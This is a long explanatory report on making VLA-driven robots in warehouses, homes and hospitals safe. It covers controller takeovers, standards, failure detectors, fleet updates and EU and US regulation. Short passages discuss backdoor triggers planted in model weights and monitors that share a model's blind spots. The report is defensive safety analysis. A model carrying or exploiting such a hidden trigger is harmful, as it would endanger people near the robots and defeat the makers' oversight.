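For an arm approaching the edge of its workspace, the simple controller only has to brake. If the arm moves at speed v, can slow down at rate a, and the check runs every Δt seconds, the takeover has to happen when the remaining distance shrinks to

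vΔt + v²/(2a)

An arm moving at 0.5 meters per second, with braking of 2 meters per second squared and a check every 10 milliseconds, can travel just under 7 centimeters before it stops. A real design adds a margin in case the model speeds the arm up between checks. The method works without anyone knowing why the model moved the arm as it did, but only for dangers that engineers can express as measurable quantities. "Too close to the wall" is much easier to express that way than "the wrong vial".

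### One control cycle

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give timings for GR00T N1.7 in simulation. One call to the model took 54 milliseconds and returned eight movements, which the robot needed 400 milliseconds to carry out. In a robot with a full set of safeguards, a cycle would look like this:

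| Step | What happens | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras and joint sensors report | Separate safety sensors lower the speed limit if someone is near |
| Proposal | The model returns eight movements | A failure detector estimates whether the task is going wrong |
| Command check | Software compares each movement with the workspace and speed limits | It shortens or rejects movements outside them |
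| Takeover check | Software calculates whether the arm could still brake in time | The simple controller takes over if the margin is gone |
| Motor control | The low-level controller sets the motor currents | A cap on the current limits the force |
| Movement | The safety controller measures actual speed, position and force | It stops the robot if any limit is exceeded |
| Contact | The arm touches something | Padding, rounded edges and low weight soften the blow |

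The steps from the command check onward repeat many times during each 400-millisecond batch of movements. Without these checks, if a hand entered the robot's path 50 milliseconds into a batch, an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second would travel another 17.5 centimeters before the batch ended.

If the command check shortens one movement, the arm will start the next from the wrong position, and the robot may knock over something it would otherwise have cleared. It is usually safer to discard the rest of the batch and request a new one from the model.

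### Why cutting power is not a safe stop for a humanoid

Machine standards distinguish three ways to stop. The control system can cut power at once, bring the machine to rest and then cut power, or bring it to rest and leave the power on. Cutting power works well for an arm bolted to the floor because brakes lock its joints. But a humanoid stays upright only through constant small corrections (Novanta, *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*), so it falls over without power.

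When a rigid rod 1.7 meters long topples about its foot, its top hits the ground at √(3gL), or about 7 meters per second. That is roughly 20 times the walking speed limit calculated above for a 60-kilogram humanoid. A robot with bending joints would crumple instead, but it would still be heavy and fall in an unpredictable direction.

A better stop brings the robot to a position it can hold without balancing. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but kneeling takes time, clear floor, battery power and a working balance controller. The controller therefore becomes part of the safety function and has to be as reliable as the rest of it. A robot holding a cup of tea also has to put the cup down first or keep it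 level while kneeling.

### Standards in late 2026

| Type of robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | New editions in 2025 |
| Driverless industrial trucks | ISO 3691-4 | In force, latest edition 2023 |
| Personal care robots | ISO 13482 | Published in 2014; ISO has drafted a wider successor for service robots |
| Balancing industrial robots | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
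| Industrial and service robots in common | ISO 25874 | Working draft in January 2026 |

ISO (2025) published the third edition of its main standard for industrial robots in February 2025. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025) replaced the 2011 edition in Europe a month later.

Existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in factories. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, finds that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when standing still.

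The planned standard for balancing robots will fill only part of the gap. ISO limits the draft to industrial environments, so it won't cover humanoids in homes. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. According to DIN, the German standards body, the European version excludes hazards from special hygiene requirements and from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A humanoid in a hospital would face the hygiene hazards and could also face those from dangerous loads.

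Another draft standard, ISO/WD 25874, may eventually help. A page from Albania's standards directorate (DPS, *ISO/WD 25874*) describes its planned safety requirements for industrial and service robots, and notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. By contrast, the first international standard for walking robots tests how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles (Jin, 2026, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*), so a robot could do well on those tests and still be dangerous to people nearby.

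Researchers have been slow to take up existing standards. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

### Detectors that watch for failure

Physical limits don't stop a robot that does the wrong thing while staying within them. Researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor the robot and raise an alarm when a task seems to be failing. Some use the VLA's internal signals. Others compare camera images with the instruction and need no access to the VLA, which makes them more useful to a firm whose foreign supplier keeps the weights secret.

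| Detector | Input | Test | Failures caught | False alarms | When it warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* (2025) | VLA's internal signals | Real arm, unfamiliar tasks | Score of at most 64, where 50 is chance | Included in the score | During the task |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | VLA's internal signals | Real robot, unfamiliar tasks | 25.8% by the time of failure | Average over rates from 0% to 40% | Before or at the failure |
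| Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian* | Images before and after each step | Simulated and real robots | 76% | 9% | After the step |
| Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense* | Series of images and the instruction | Real recordings | 79% | 30% | After the task |
| Lin and colleagues | Last ten images | Simulation | 91% of all cases judged correctly | Included in that figure | Every ten steps |

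SAFE's score is the chance that the detector rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one. It averaged 78% on unfamiliar tasks in simulation and fell to 64% or less on a real robot arm. The SAFE paper suggests the score fell because failures in the more varied real tasks had less in common.

Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector only on what happens before a failure, because later signals would teach it to recognize failures that had already happened. On real-robot tasks, its average early-detection rate was 47.6% for familiar tasks and 25.8% for unfamiliar ones. The second result is weak, since alarms that were equally likely in good and bad runs would score up to 20%. The AI model Gemini labeled the moment of failure in each video, so the timing depends on the accuracy of those labels.

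The test for I-FailSense is easier than its name suggests because the "failures" are successful recordings paired with the wrong instruction, so the robot never drops or misses anything. When Pacaud and colleagues ran the released detector on three new sets of real recordings, it judged only 43% to 53% of the robots' actions correctly. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a different method that needs neither examples of failure nor a second model.

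Good scores can also be misleading, because in many simulated tests a failed run lasts until time runs out while a successful one ends early. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found that elapsed time alone separated failures from successes perfectly. SAFE avoided this problem in its own simulated tests by comparing runs at the same length.

### Whether an alarm helps

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something about the problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved simulated runs at regular intervals, then restarted them from each saved point to see what could still succeed. Of 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a point from which carrying on would probably have worked. With a scripted recovery (freeze, lower and release the object if necessary, pull back), the number rose to 34. In the 14 cases, the last point from which carrying on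 would probably have worked typically came at step 44 of 220. One monitor they tested, which checks for lack of progress, raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

False alarms are the other difficulty. The researchers set a detector similar to SAFE to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but it gave them in 26.5% of new successful runs. Podolinsky and colleagues' method does better because it does not set a threshold when the data can't support the specified rates, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target. When it did set one, the specified false-alarm rate held on unfamiliar tasks in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the older methods.

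Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If p is the share of tasks that fail, d the share of failures the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

pd / (pd + (1−p)f)

With Guardian's rates and a robot that fails once in 100 tasks, this comes to about 8%, or one real alarm in 13.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that if every alarm makes the robot stop and start over, even a detector that caught every failure would waste more time than it saved once it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. But they count only time. Suppose one task in 10,000 would injure someone, and a detector with Guardian's rates warned early enough to prevent it. Stopping at every alarm would then be worthwhile if an injury is at least 1,200 times as costly as an unnecessary stop. If a scald costs $50,000, each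 unnecessary stop could cost up to about $42. The harder problem is that the robot would needlessly interrupt one task in 11, and its owner might well switch the detector off.

A detector that reports an error late can still help if the harm has not yet happened. In Guardian's tests on a real arm, people moved or swapped objects while the robot was stacking cups. With Guardian checking each step and allowing up to three retries, the robot succeeded 11 times out of 20, compared with twice without it. A similar check could catch a missing vial before a patient misses a dose, but it would detect spilled tea only after the spill.

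### When the detector shares the model's blind spot

SAFE and the detector by Podolinsky and colleagues both read signals from inside the VLA. Those signals do not include the true positions of objects, so if the backbone places the edge of a glass two centimeters too far to the left, the signals may look just as they do when a task is going well.

A separate detector can have the same weakness if it comes from the same model family. Pacaud and colleagues tested Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a larger relative of the backbone in GR00T N1.7, as a failure detector. Before any extra training, it correctly judged 59% to 78% of the robots' actions. A robot maker might choose it to supervise GR00T because both come from NVIDIA and work well together, but the two models may have been trained on much of the same visual data.

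Guardian misdescribed the image in 68% to 93% of the cases it got wrong, depending on the test set, and reasoned incorrectly in the rest. No study cited here measured how often a detector and a VLA that share a backbone miss the same error. Until someone does, a different kind of sensor is the safer choice. Contact sensors in the fingers register a failed grasp regardless of how the glass looks on camera.

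### Managing the whole fleet

The measures so far protect people from one robot. Robots that share a model can go wrong together, so measures are also needed to limit how many do, and some of these depend on the supplier.

| Measure | Open weights | Licensed weights on the robot | Remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Maker alone | Only if the maker may refuse updates | Only while the supplier keeps the version running |
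| Update a few robots first | Maker alone | Maker, unless the supplier updates robots directly | Supplier must run both versions |
| Return to the old version | Maker alone | Only if the license still covers it | Supplier must restore it |
| Log events | Maker alone | Maker alone, except for internal signals | Supplier must identify the version behind each answer |
| Fall back to local control | Maker alone | Maker alone | Maker alone |
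| Stop the fleet | Maker alone | Maker alone | Maker alone |

Updating a few computers first would have contained the CrowdStrike crash, because that fault appeared at once. Detecting rarer faults takes more robots and more time. If an update causes one failure per 1,000 robot-days, a trial on 100 robots for a week has a 50% chance of revealing it, and a trial on 500 robots for two weeks has a 99.9% chance. If the fault appears once in 100,000 robot-days, even the larger trial has only a 7% chance. The maker can improve the odds by running the trial in varied homes and wards, including some with a lot of glass.

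To return to an old version quickly, the robot has to keep a copy of it, along with the matching adaptation and camera settings. Nobody has tested the old version with new settings. Going back can also reopen a security hole that the update closed.

A useful event log records the exact checkpoint, the camera images, the model's output and every intervention by the safety layer. Those interventions are worth reviewing even when nobody was hurt. If the arm starts hitting its speed limit twice as often after an update, something has changed in the model. In a home, the log also captures private life on video, so the maker might keep only the minute or so before each intervention.

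When a remote service fails, the robot needs an onboard program that can finish the current movement safely, put down what it is holding and move out of the way. The program should work without the network and without calling for human help, since thousands of robots may lose their connection at once.

### When the fleet stop becomes the common cause

A stop command for the whole fleet is the last resort against a dangerous update, but it can also disable every robot at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, an event that hit all of them occurred once every 274 years on average. If someone triggered the fleet stop by mistake once every 50 years, that would be more than five times as frequent as the failures the command is meant to contain. An attacker who stole the command could also use it.

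Some systems stop a robot when it misses a regular "all clear" signal. This protects against a robot that nobody can reach, but it also means that every server outage stops the whole fleet. It is usually better for a robot that loses contact to continue simple, low-risk tasks under local control and stop fully only on a signed command.

The maker can also narrow the command to stop only robots with a certain checkpoint, or only one activity, such as carrying hot drinks. Requiring two people to approve a full stop reduces mistakes but delays it by minutes. Stopping on a stairway or in front of a hospital lift creates a new hazard, and the passengers stranded on Wuhan's ring road were in cars that had simply stopped. The command should therefore send robots to a safe place where possible.

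### The safeguards in the three robots

In the warehouse, the fence and the robot's physical limits provide nearly all the protection, and cutting power stops a fixed arm safely. If a worker enters to clear a jam, a switch on the gate stops the robot regardless of what the model is doing.

The home robot is harder to make safe. A force limit prevents it from crushing a hand against the worktop, and a speed limit softens a collision, but neither prevents it from scalding someone with a hot drink. The maker also needs rules about what the robot carries. The robot could carry hot drinks only in lidded mugs, keep them at least half a meter from anyone and set them on a table instead of handing them over. These rules would hold even if the model misjudged every glass it handled, provided that the robot can tell a hot drink from a cold one. A temperature sensor in the hand does this more reliably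 than a camera.

In the hospital, force limits protect a patient whom the cart bumps into, but a robot can deliver the wrong vial at walking pace without touching anyone. Guardian caught 85% of cases in which a robot handled the wrong object and 61% of those in which it left the right object in the wrong place or state, which is far too few for medicines. A barcode scan when the robot picks up the vial and another at the bedside would catch nearly all mix-ups. If the vial were also in a locked drawer that opened only after a matching scan, most of the remaining mix-ups would delay the medicine instead of giving the patient the wrong one. A missing vial would also be noticed, because the second scan would never happen.

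If the first scalds led the household robot's maker to suspect the checkpoint, the maker could disable glass handling in all its humanoids within minutes and still let them fold laundry. The hospital robot's maker could do the same for glass vials, but only if someone told it which checkpoint was at fault.

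## How public authorities oversee the robot and the model

The maker of a hospital robot can't learn that its model checkpoint misjudges glass until someone connects a missing vial with a scald caused by another brand of robot. A public authority is well placed to make that connection because it can collect reports from firms that never talk to each other. But hardly any authority has power over the model itself. European product law mainly covers the finished robot, and the newest American rule depends on where a company builds the robot.

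### European approval of the robot

From 20 January 2027, new machinery sold in the European Union must comply with the Machinery Regulation. The maker assesses the risks, compiles technical documentation, declares that the machine meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark. For most machines, no outsider checks the design first.

An independent testing organization must examine any system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. A robot whose VLA moves the arm while a conventional safety controller stops it doesn't need this examination. This makes sense to the extent that the safety controller provides the protection, but it means a maker that follows good engineering practice may never have to show its model to anyone. The regulation doesn't make clear whether a model whose weights stay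 fixed after training counts as self-evolving.

Some of the paperwork concerns the model. If the robot's safe operation depends on sensor data, the documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's limits and the data and tests used in developing it. A firm that downloaded its checkpoint can describe its own adaptation but depends on the supplier for the rest. The robot must also be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and log each version of its safety software uploaded after the sale. A maker might leave the VLA off both records and argue that the safety controller alone keeps people safe. The scald at home is a good counterexample, because the tea spilled while the arm was within all its limits.

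The humanoid in that home may not count as machinery under the regulation, which excludes household appliances that fall under the Union's rules for electrical or radio equipment. It is debatable whether a robot that makes tea and tidies up is an appliance. If it is, those rules apply, and the Union's general product safety law covers risks they don't address.

National authorities can order a maker to correct a dangerous robot, stop selling it or recall it, and they share their findings with other member states. An order can therefore affect one brand across the Union. It doesn't cover the other two brands that use the same checkpoint, and the authority may not know they use it.

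### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act originally treated some AI safety components in machinery as "high-risk", which brings duties to manage risks, keep logs and report serious incidents. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used on their own, for example to screen job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

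Under the amendments, the AI Act's high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission is to add health and safety requirements for AI in machinery under the Machinery Regulation. This addresses machine builders' objection to satisfying two laws for one product. But the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will no longer apply directly to a warehouse robot, and new design requirements might not replace that duty.

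The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce their suppliers' duties. It can demand documents, test a model and, if necessary, order the supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall it. In principle, this is the power needed to address the three-robot problem.

In practice, the AI Office would probably have no grounds to use its powers here. Ordinary suppliers' duties mostly concern documentation and copyright, and a supplier doesn't breach them when its model misjudges where the edge of a glass is. Suppliers must report serious incidents only for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training a VLA with a few billion parameters normally takes far fewer, and the VLA may not even count as a general-purpose model.

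### Reports of security flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software, including any remote processing they need to work. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn of attackers exploiting a flaw in their product have had to warn the national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours and send more details within 72 hours. The duty also applies to severe security incidents and to products already on the market.

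These reports would not include the glass fault, because it involves no attack. A planted trigger would be reportable only once an attacker had used it. Even the flaw in DJI's vacuums might not have qualified, since the man who found it meant no harm and DJI found no evidence of misuse.

The Act's other duties may help more. From 11 December 2027, makers must draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's main software components. National authorities can collect these lists for a whole category of products to find out which components the Union depends on. They may share only anonymous, aggregated results. Such a survey could show, for example, that half of Europe's hospital robots use one checkpoint. But the Act doesn't specify whether a checkpoint counts as a component.

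None of these three laws bans a robot because of its supplier's nationality, but the Cyber Resilience Act requires authorities to consider non-technical risks, such as pressure from a foreign government on a supplier. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a law that could exclude high-risk foreign suppliers from critical sectors.

### The American listing of foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications in the United States, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorization before anyone may import or sell them, and new products on the list can't get it. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may still sell robot models the agency authorized earlier, owners may keep using their robots, and the listing doesn't affect federal government purchases.

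According to the law firm Pillsbury, the listing covers robots that move along the ground, can operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds with their docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or perception. The definition expressly includes AI model weights in that software. It excludes fixed industrial arms, medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and road vehicles.

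The mention of weights has little effect because the listing applies only to "foreign-produced" robots, and Sidley concludes that coverage "turns entirely on hardware provenance". A robot counts as domestic if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of all components.

If a company builds a humanoid in Ohio from $20,000 worth of components, including $13,500 worth of American parts, the domestic share is 67.5% and the listing does not cover the robot. This holds even if the robot runs a checkpoint from a Chinese laboratory, because a free download adds nothing to the cost of components. The listing does cover a humanoid built in Korea, even if it runs NVIDIA's model.

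The threshold will rise in 2029, to 70% according to K&L Gates, which cites the FCC's published answers, or to 75% according to Sidley's reading of the underlying regulation. At 75%, the Ohio company would need American parts worth more than $15,000. MoFo's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the component-cost condition doesn't apply to products that are commercially available off the shelf, but Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the listing, says this exemption is only for government purchases. If MoFo is right, a company could assemble a mass-market humanoid in Ohio almost entirely from Chinese parts.

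Of the three robots in the example, the listing would clearly exclude only the warehouse arm, because it is fixed to the floor. It would cover the other two if their makers built them abroad, unless the FDA regulated the hospital cart as a medical device, in which case the cart would be excluded. The glass fault does not affect whether a robot is covered, because the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) bases the listing on supply-chain and cybersecurity risks, such as surveillance and remote takeover.

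### Conditional approval and updates

A maker of foreign-produced robots has until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Department of War for a conditional approval. The model's origin comes up only at this point in the process, where Sidley notes that applicants must state the country of origin of the robot's design and onboard software. That requirement might not cover a planner that runs on a remote server, although the definition of a robot includes remote software.

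According to MoFo, the department considers security risk, supply chain resilience and the applicant's commitment to manufacturing in the United States. Applicants must submit a parts list and a plan with committed investment. An applicant whose supply chain relies heavily on China is very unlikely to succeed. None of the criteria that MoFo and Sidley describe concerns how often the robot injures people.

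The FCC's rules would otherwise have blocked even security patches for robots it authorized before the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC's *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026) allows these robots to receive software updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including updates that keep them working. A checkpoint that improves how a robot handles glass should qualify, but it is less certain that one teaching it to cook would.

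The waiver doesn't cover hardware, so a maker that wanted to add a second camera to solve the glass problem would need individual permission. The FCC first gave such permission for a robot in October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received it for foreign-made factory robots.

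Wiley also describes a rule that covers components regardless of the device's brand. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorize certain devices if they contain "logic-bearing" parts from companies on its list. It soon used the rule to keep two products off the market because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei. But the rule applies to hardware, and Wiley points out that there is no central list of all the companies whose parts trigger it. A similar rule for models would be even harder to apply, since a checkpoint has no serial number and anyone can rename it.

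### A rule that does look at software

The U.S. Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, from January 2025, bars certain communication and automated-driving software if the developer is in China or Russia, or under the control or jurisdiction of either. Sidley reports that the software ban starts with model year 2027 and the ban on connectivity hardware with model year 2030. By contrast, the robot listing took effect immediately and treats Germany the same as China.

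The vehicle rule doesn't cover domestic robots, but a software rule for them might resemble it. Under such a rule, the owner of the Ohio company would have to find out who developed its model, even if the motors were American. A Korean humanoid running an American model might comply.

GR00T N1.7 would be a difficult case because NVIDIA built it on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The vehicle rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. If the same wording covered robots, and if weights counted as software, NVIDIA's published model might be exempt. A robot maker that adapted the model and kept the adapted weights private could lose the exemption, even if it had added nothing Chinese.

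### American measures on Chinese open-weight models

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) writes that the country instead uses procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American competitors.

The procurement bans are narrow. In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the Select Committee on the CCP welcomes an order that removed one Chinese company's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, is promoting the No Adversarial AI Act, which would extend the ban to AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries. Congress has not passed the bill, and it also concerns federal systems, so a private hospital could still use a robot with a Chinese model.

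On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that the models are widely used but hard to track, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Replacing it can then take months. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committees' recommendations, including a standard for documenting where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. The companies in the investigation used the models for customer service, coding and inventory, but the committees' concern about renamed models applies just as well to robots.

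### Whether origin is a useful test

Alden makes the security case for the robot listing. A connected robot constantly senses its surroundings, takes commands over a network and can act physically. A hostile government could spy through it, disable it, withhold its updates or turn it against people. Keeping the data inside the United States would address only the spying. Alden also argues that acting now is much cheaper than replacing millions of robots later. The House committees make a similar comparison with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove.

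For models, the CNAS (2026) report on Chinese AI adds that widespread use of these systems gives the Chinese government leverage and its intelligence services more opportunities, even if nobody in Beijing acts to bring this about. The best technical argument for considering a model's origin is that neither testing nor inspection can rule out a planted trigger, so it is reasonable to ask who trained the model and who could pressure them.

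The listing excludes robots based on where they are made, regardless of where their models come from. It keeps out a German robot with an American model but allows a robot from Ohio with a Chinese model. The listing may still reduce the risk of hidden access in hardware, but it is poorly suited to addressing risks from the model.

The listing also burdens robot makers. Alden concedes that the American robot-parts industry is underdeveloped and that makers may find the 65% threshold very difficult to meet in the short run. Alden proposes that the Department of War grant conditional approvals to companies that assemble robots in the United States from allied suppliers' parts. Until the department publishes clear criteria, small makers have to plan products without knowing whether they will be allowed to sell them.

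Researchers worry about access to Unitree's robots. Alden says American laboratories and startups rely overwhelmingly on them, but considers the concern unfounded because an institution can import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing or development. The FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40, which Alden supports. Forty robots are plenty for one laboratory's experiments, but even running 20 hours a day, they would take more than ten years to complete the 3 million failure-free hours needed to show that dangerous failures are very rare.

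The more basic objection to a ban is that regulators cannot tell from a model's origin whether a robot can find the edge of a glass. A foreign model may be better tested than a domestic one. If a ban pushed five makers from several foreign models onto one domestic model, it would remove one kind of risk but could increase the harm on the worst day, because a single fault could affect all five makers' robots. A government that restricts foreign models for security reasons would still need a separate safety test, and the restriction might make it less likely to develop one.

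### When supply stops

A model's origin also matters because the supplier's own government can cut off foreign customers. In June 2026 the United States ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide, including for Americans, and called the order disproportionate.

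Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that access ended on 12 June and quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty". Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports the Commission's objection. dpa-AFX's *Nach US-Blockade* (2026) shows that the cut-off was temporary.

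These were general-purpose models, and none of the reports mentions a robot. But if a humanoid's planner had run on such a service, the robot would have lost access without warning, as in an outage, except that the supplier could not have decided to restore it.

China has considered restrictions of its own. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting exports of the most advanced models. In November the House committees still said that Beijing had reportedly considered such limits. They also note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a supplier can tighten access without a government order.

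Open weights limit the harm if a supplier stops releasing models abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. If Alibaba stopped releasing new Qwen models abroad, NVIDIA could keep using the version inside GR00T N1.7, and robots already in service would keep working as before. The robot maker would lose future versions, including corrections. If the supplier fixed the glass fault in a new checkpoint but its government blocked the export, the foreign robot maker would know about the danger and have to retrain the model itself.

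A robot maker can prepare for being cut off from the model for political or commercial reasons by keeping a tested fallback that runs locally and, where its license permits, a stored copy of the model's weights. Preparing is easier for a warehouse arm with a few fixed tasks than for a humanoid that depends on a large remote planner.

### Which authority would see the shared fault

Under the European Union's general product safety law, the maker of a consumer product must use an online system called the Safety Business Gateway to report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. In the United States, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Other authorities oversee workplaces, and hospitals often report medication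 errors through their own systems.

| Event | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid scalds someone at home | National product-safety authority | CPSC |
| Warehouse robot loses a few seconds | Nobody | Nobody |
| Warehouse robot seriously injures a worker | National labor inspectorate, and possibly the machinery authority | Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| Hospital robot loses a vial and a patient misses a dose | Hospital or health authority | Hospital or state system; the FDA if the robot is a medical device |
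| Attacker exploits a trigger in the weights | National cybersecurity team and ENISA | No general duty on robot makers to report it |
| Supplier finds the fault in its checkpoint | AI Office, if the model has systemic risk and the fault causes a serious incident | No authority with a general duty to receive such a report |

Each authority would see only one robot and one accident. The product-safety official would have no reason to read reports about missing medicines, and the health authority would probably classify the missed dose as a delivery error. Failed grasps in the warehouse might be the best early warning, since they waste seconds without hurting anyone and the robot's sensors record every one, but nobody has to report them.

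An authority would see the pattern sooner if reports were pooled across brands. Suppose three brands each have one serious accident with glass every two months, and an authority needs six accidents to suspect a shared cause. It would take four months to reach six with pooled reports, but a year with reports from one brand.

Confidentiality rules make it harder to pool reports in the United States. The law generally prevents the CPSC from publishing a company's defect report until the company has agreed to a remedy or the commission has started proceedings. This encourages companies to report early, but it also means the hospital robot's maker would not hear about the scalds from the CPSC in time.

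### Recording the model and ordering a correction

No rule described here requires an accident report to name the checkpoint. The European machinery rules come closest with their record of safety-related software, followed by the software bill of materials from late 2027, but neither record has to accompany the report. In the United States, K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed requiring applicants to disclose hardware and software bills of materials. That would create a record when a robot enters the market, though it could be out of date after the first new checkpoint.

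Authorities can order a correction from a robot maker more easily than from a model supplier. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission usually negotiates recalls, but after a hearing it can order a company to repair, replace or refund a dangerous product. Its powers extend to component parts of consumer products, but it is unclear whether model weights on a foreign website count as a component part. The EU's AI Office could order a supplier to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but only on the grounds the AI Act allows. If the model's weights are open, the order would only stop new downloads.

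The robot maker is therefore the practical target. An authority would need to send three separate orders to correct the three robots, which is manageable if it knows which robots they are. The authority should also order the narrowest remedy that works, such as a temporary ban on handling glass, so that no hospital loses all its deliveries that morning.

### Proposals to close the gap

When a defective part is used in several manufacturers' vehicles, American law already requires both the part's maker and each vehicle manufacturer to report to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The Federal Aviation Administration can go further and issue a binding safety order for an engine or other equipment, which applies to every aircraft carrying that equipment. Both systems work because the regulator can identify the part. In a similar system for robots, the regulator would need to be able to identify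 the foundation model in each one.

The House committees recommend an AI bill of materials to find Chinese models, but the same inventory could show which robots contain a faulty model, wherever it came from. It would have to record a model's ancestors as well as its name, because adaptation changes the file and therefore its digital fingerprint. The entry for a Korean robot might list the maker's adapted checkpoint, followed by its ancestors from newest to oldest, GR00T N1.7, Cosmos-Reason2-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct. If accident reports included this entry, an official could search for every report with the same ancestor.

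Robot makers would object that their choice of supplier is a trade secret. Regulators could meet most of that objection by keeping the inventory confidential and telling firms only that they share a faulty component. They would also have to secure the inventory well, since a list of every robot with a particular weakness would be valuable to an attacker. Keeping the inventory accurate would be harder. A maker that bought an already renamed model may not know which models it was derived from, so the duty to disclose them would have to begin with the supplier. Anonymous publishers of open weights would be the most likely to ignore that duty.

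An inventory is also useful only if somebody acts on a match. The simplest arrangement would be to have one national authority receive the reports, ask the supplier to investigate and warn every maker that uses the checkpoint. The authority would not need the power to recall the model. In the three-robot example, a message to the hospital robot's maker after the first few scalds might be enough, because that maker can already stop its robot from handling glass vials.
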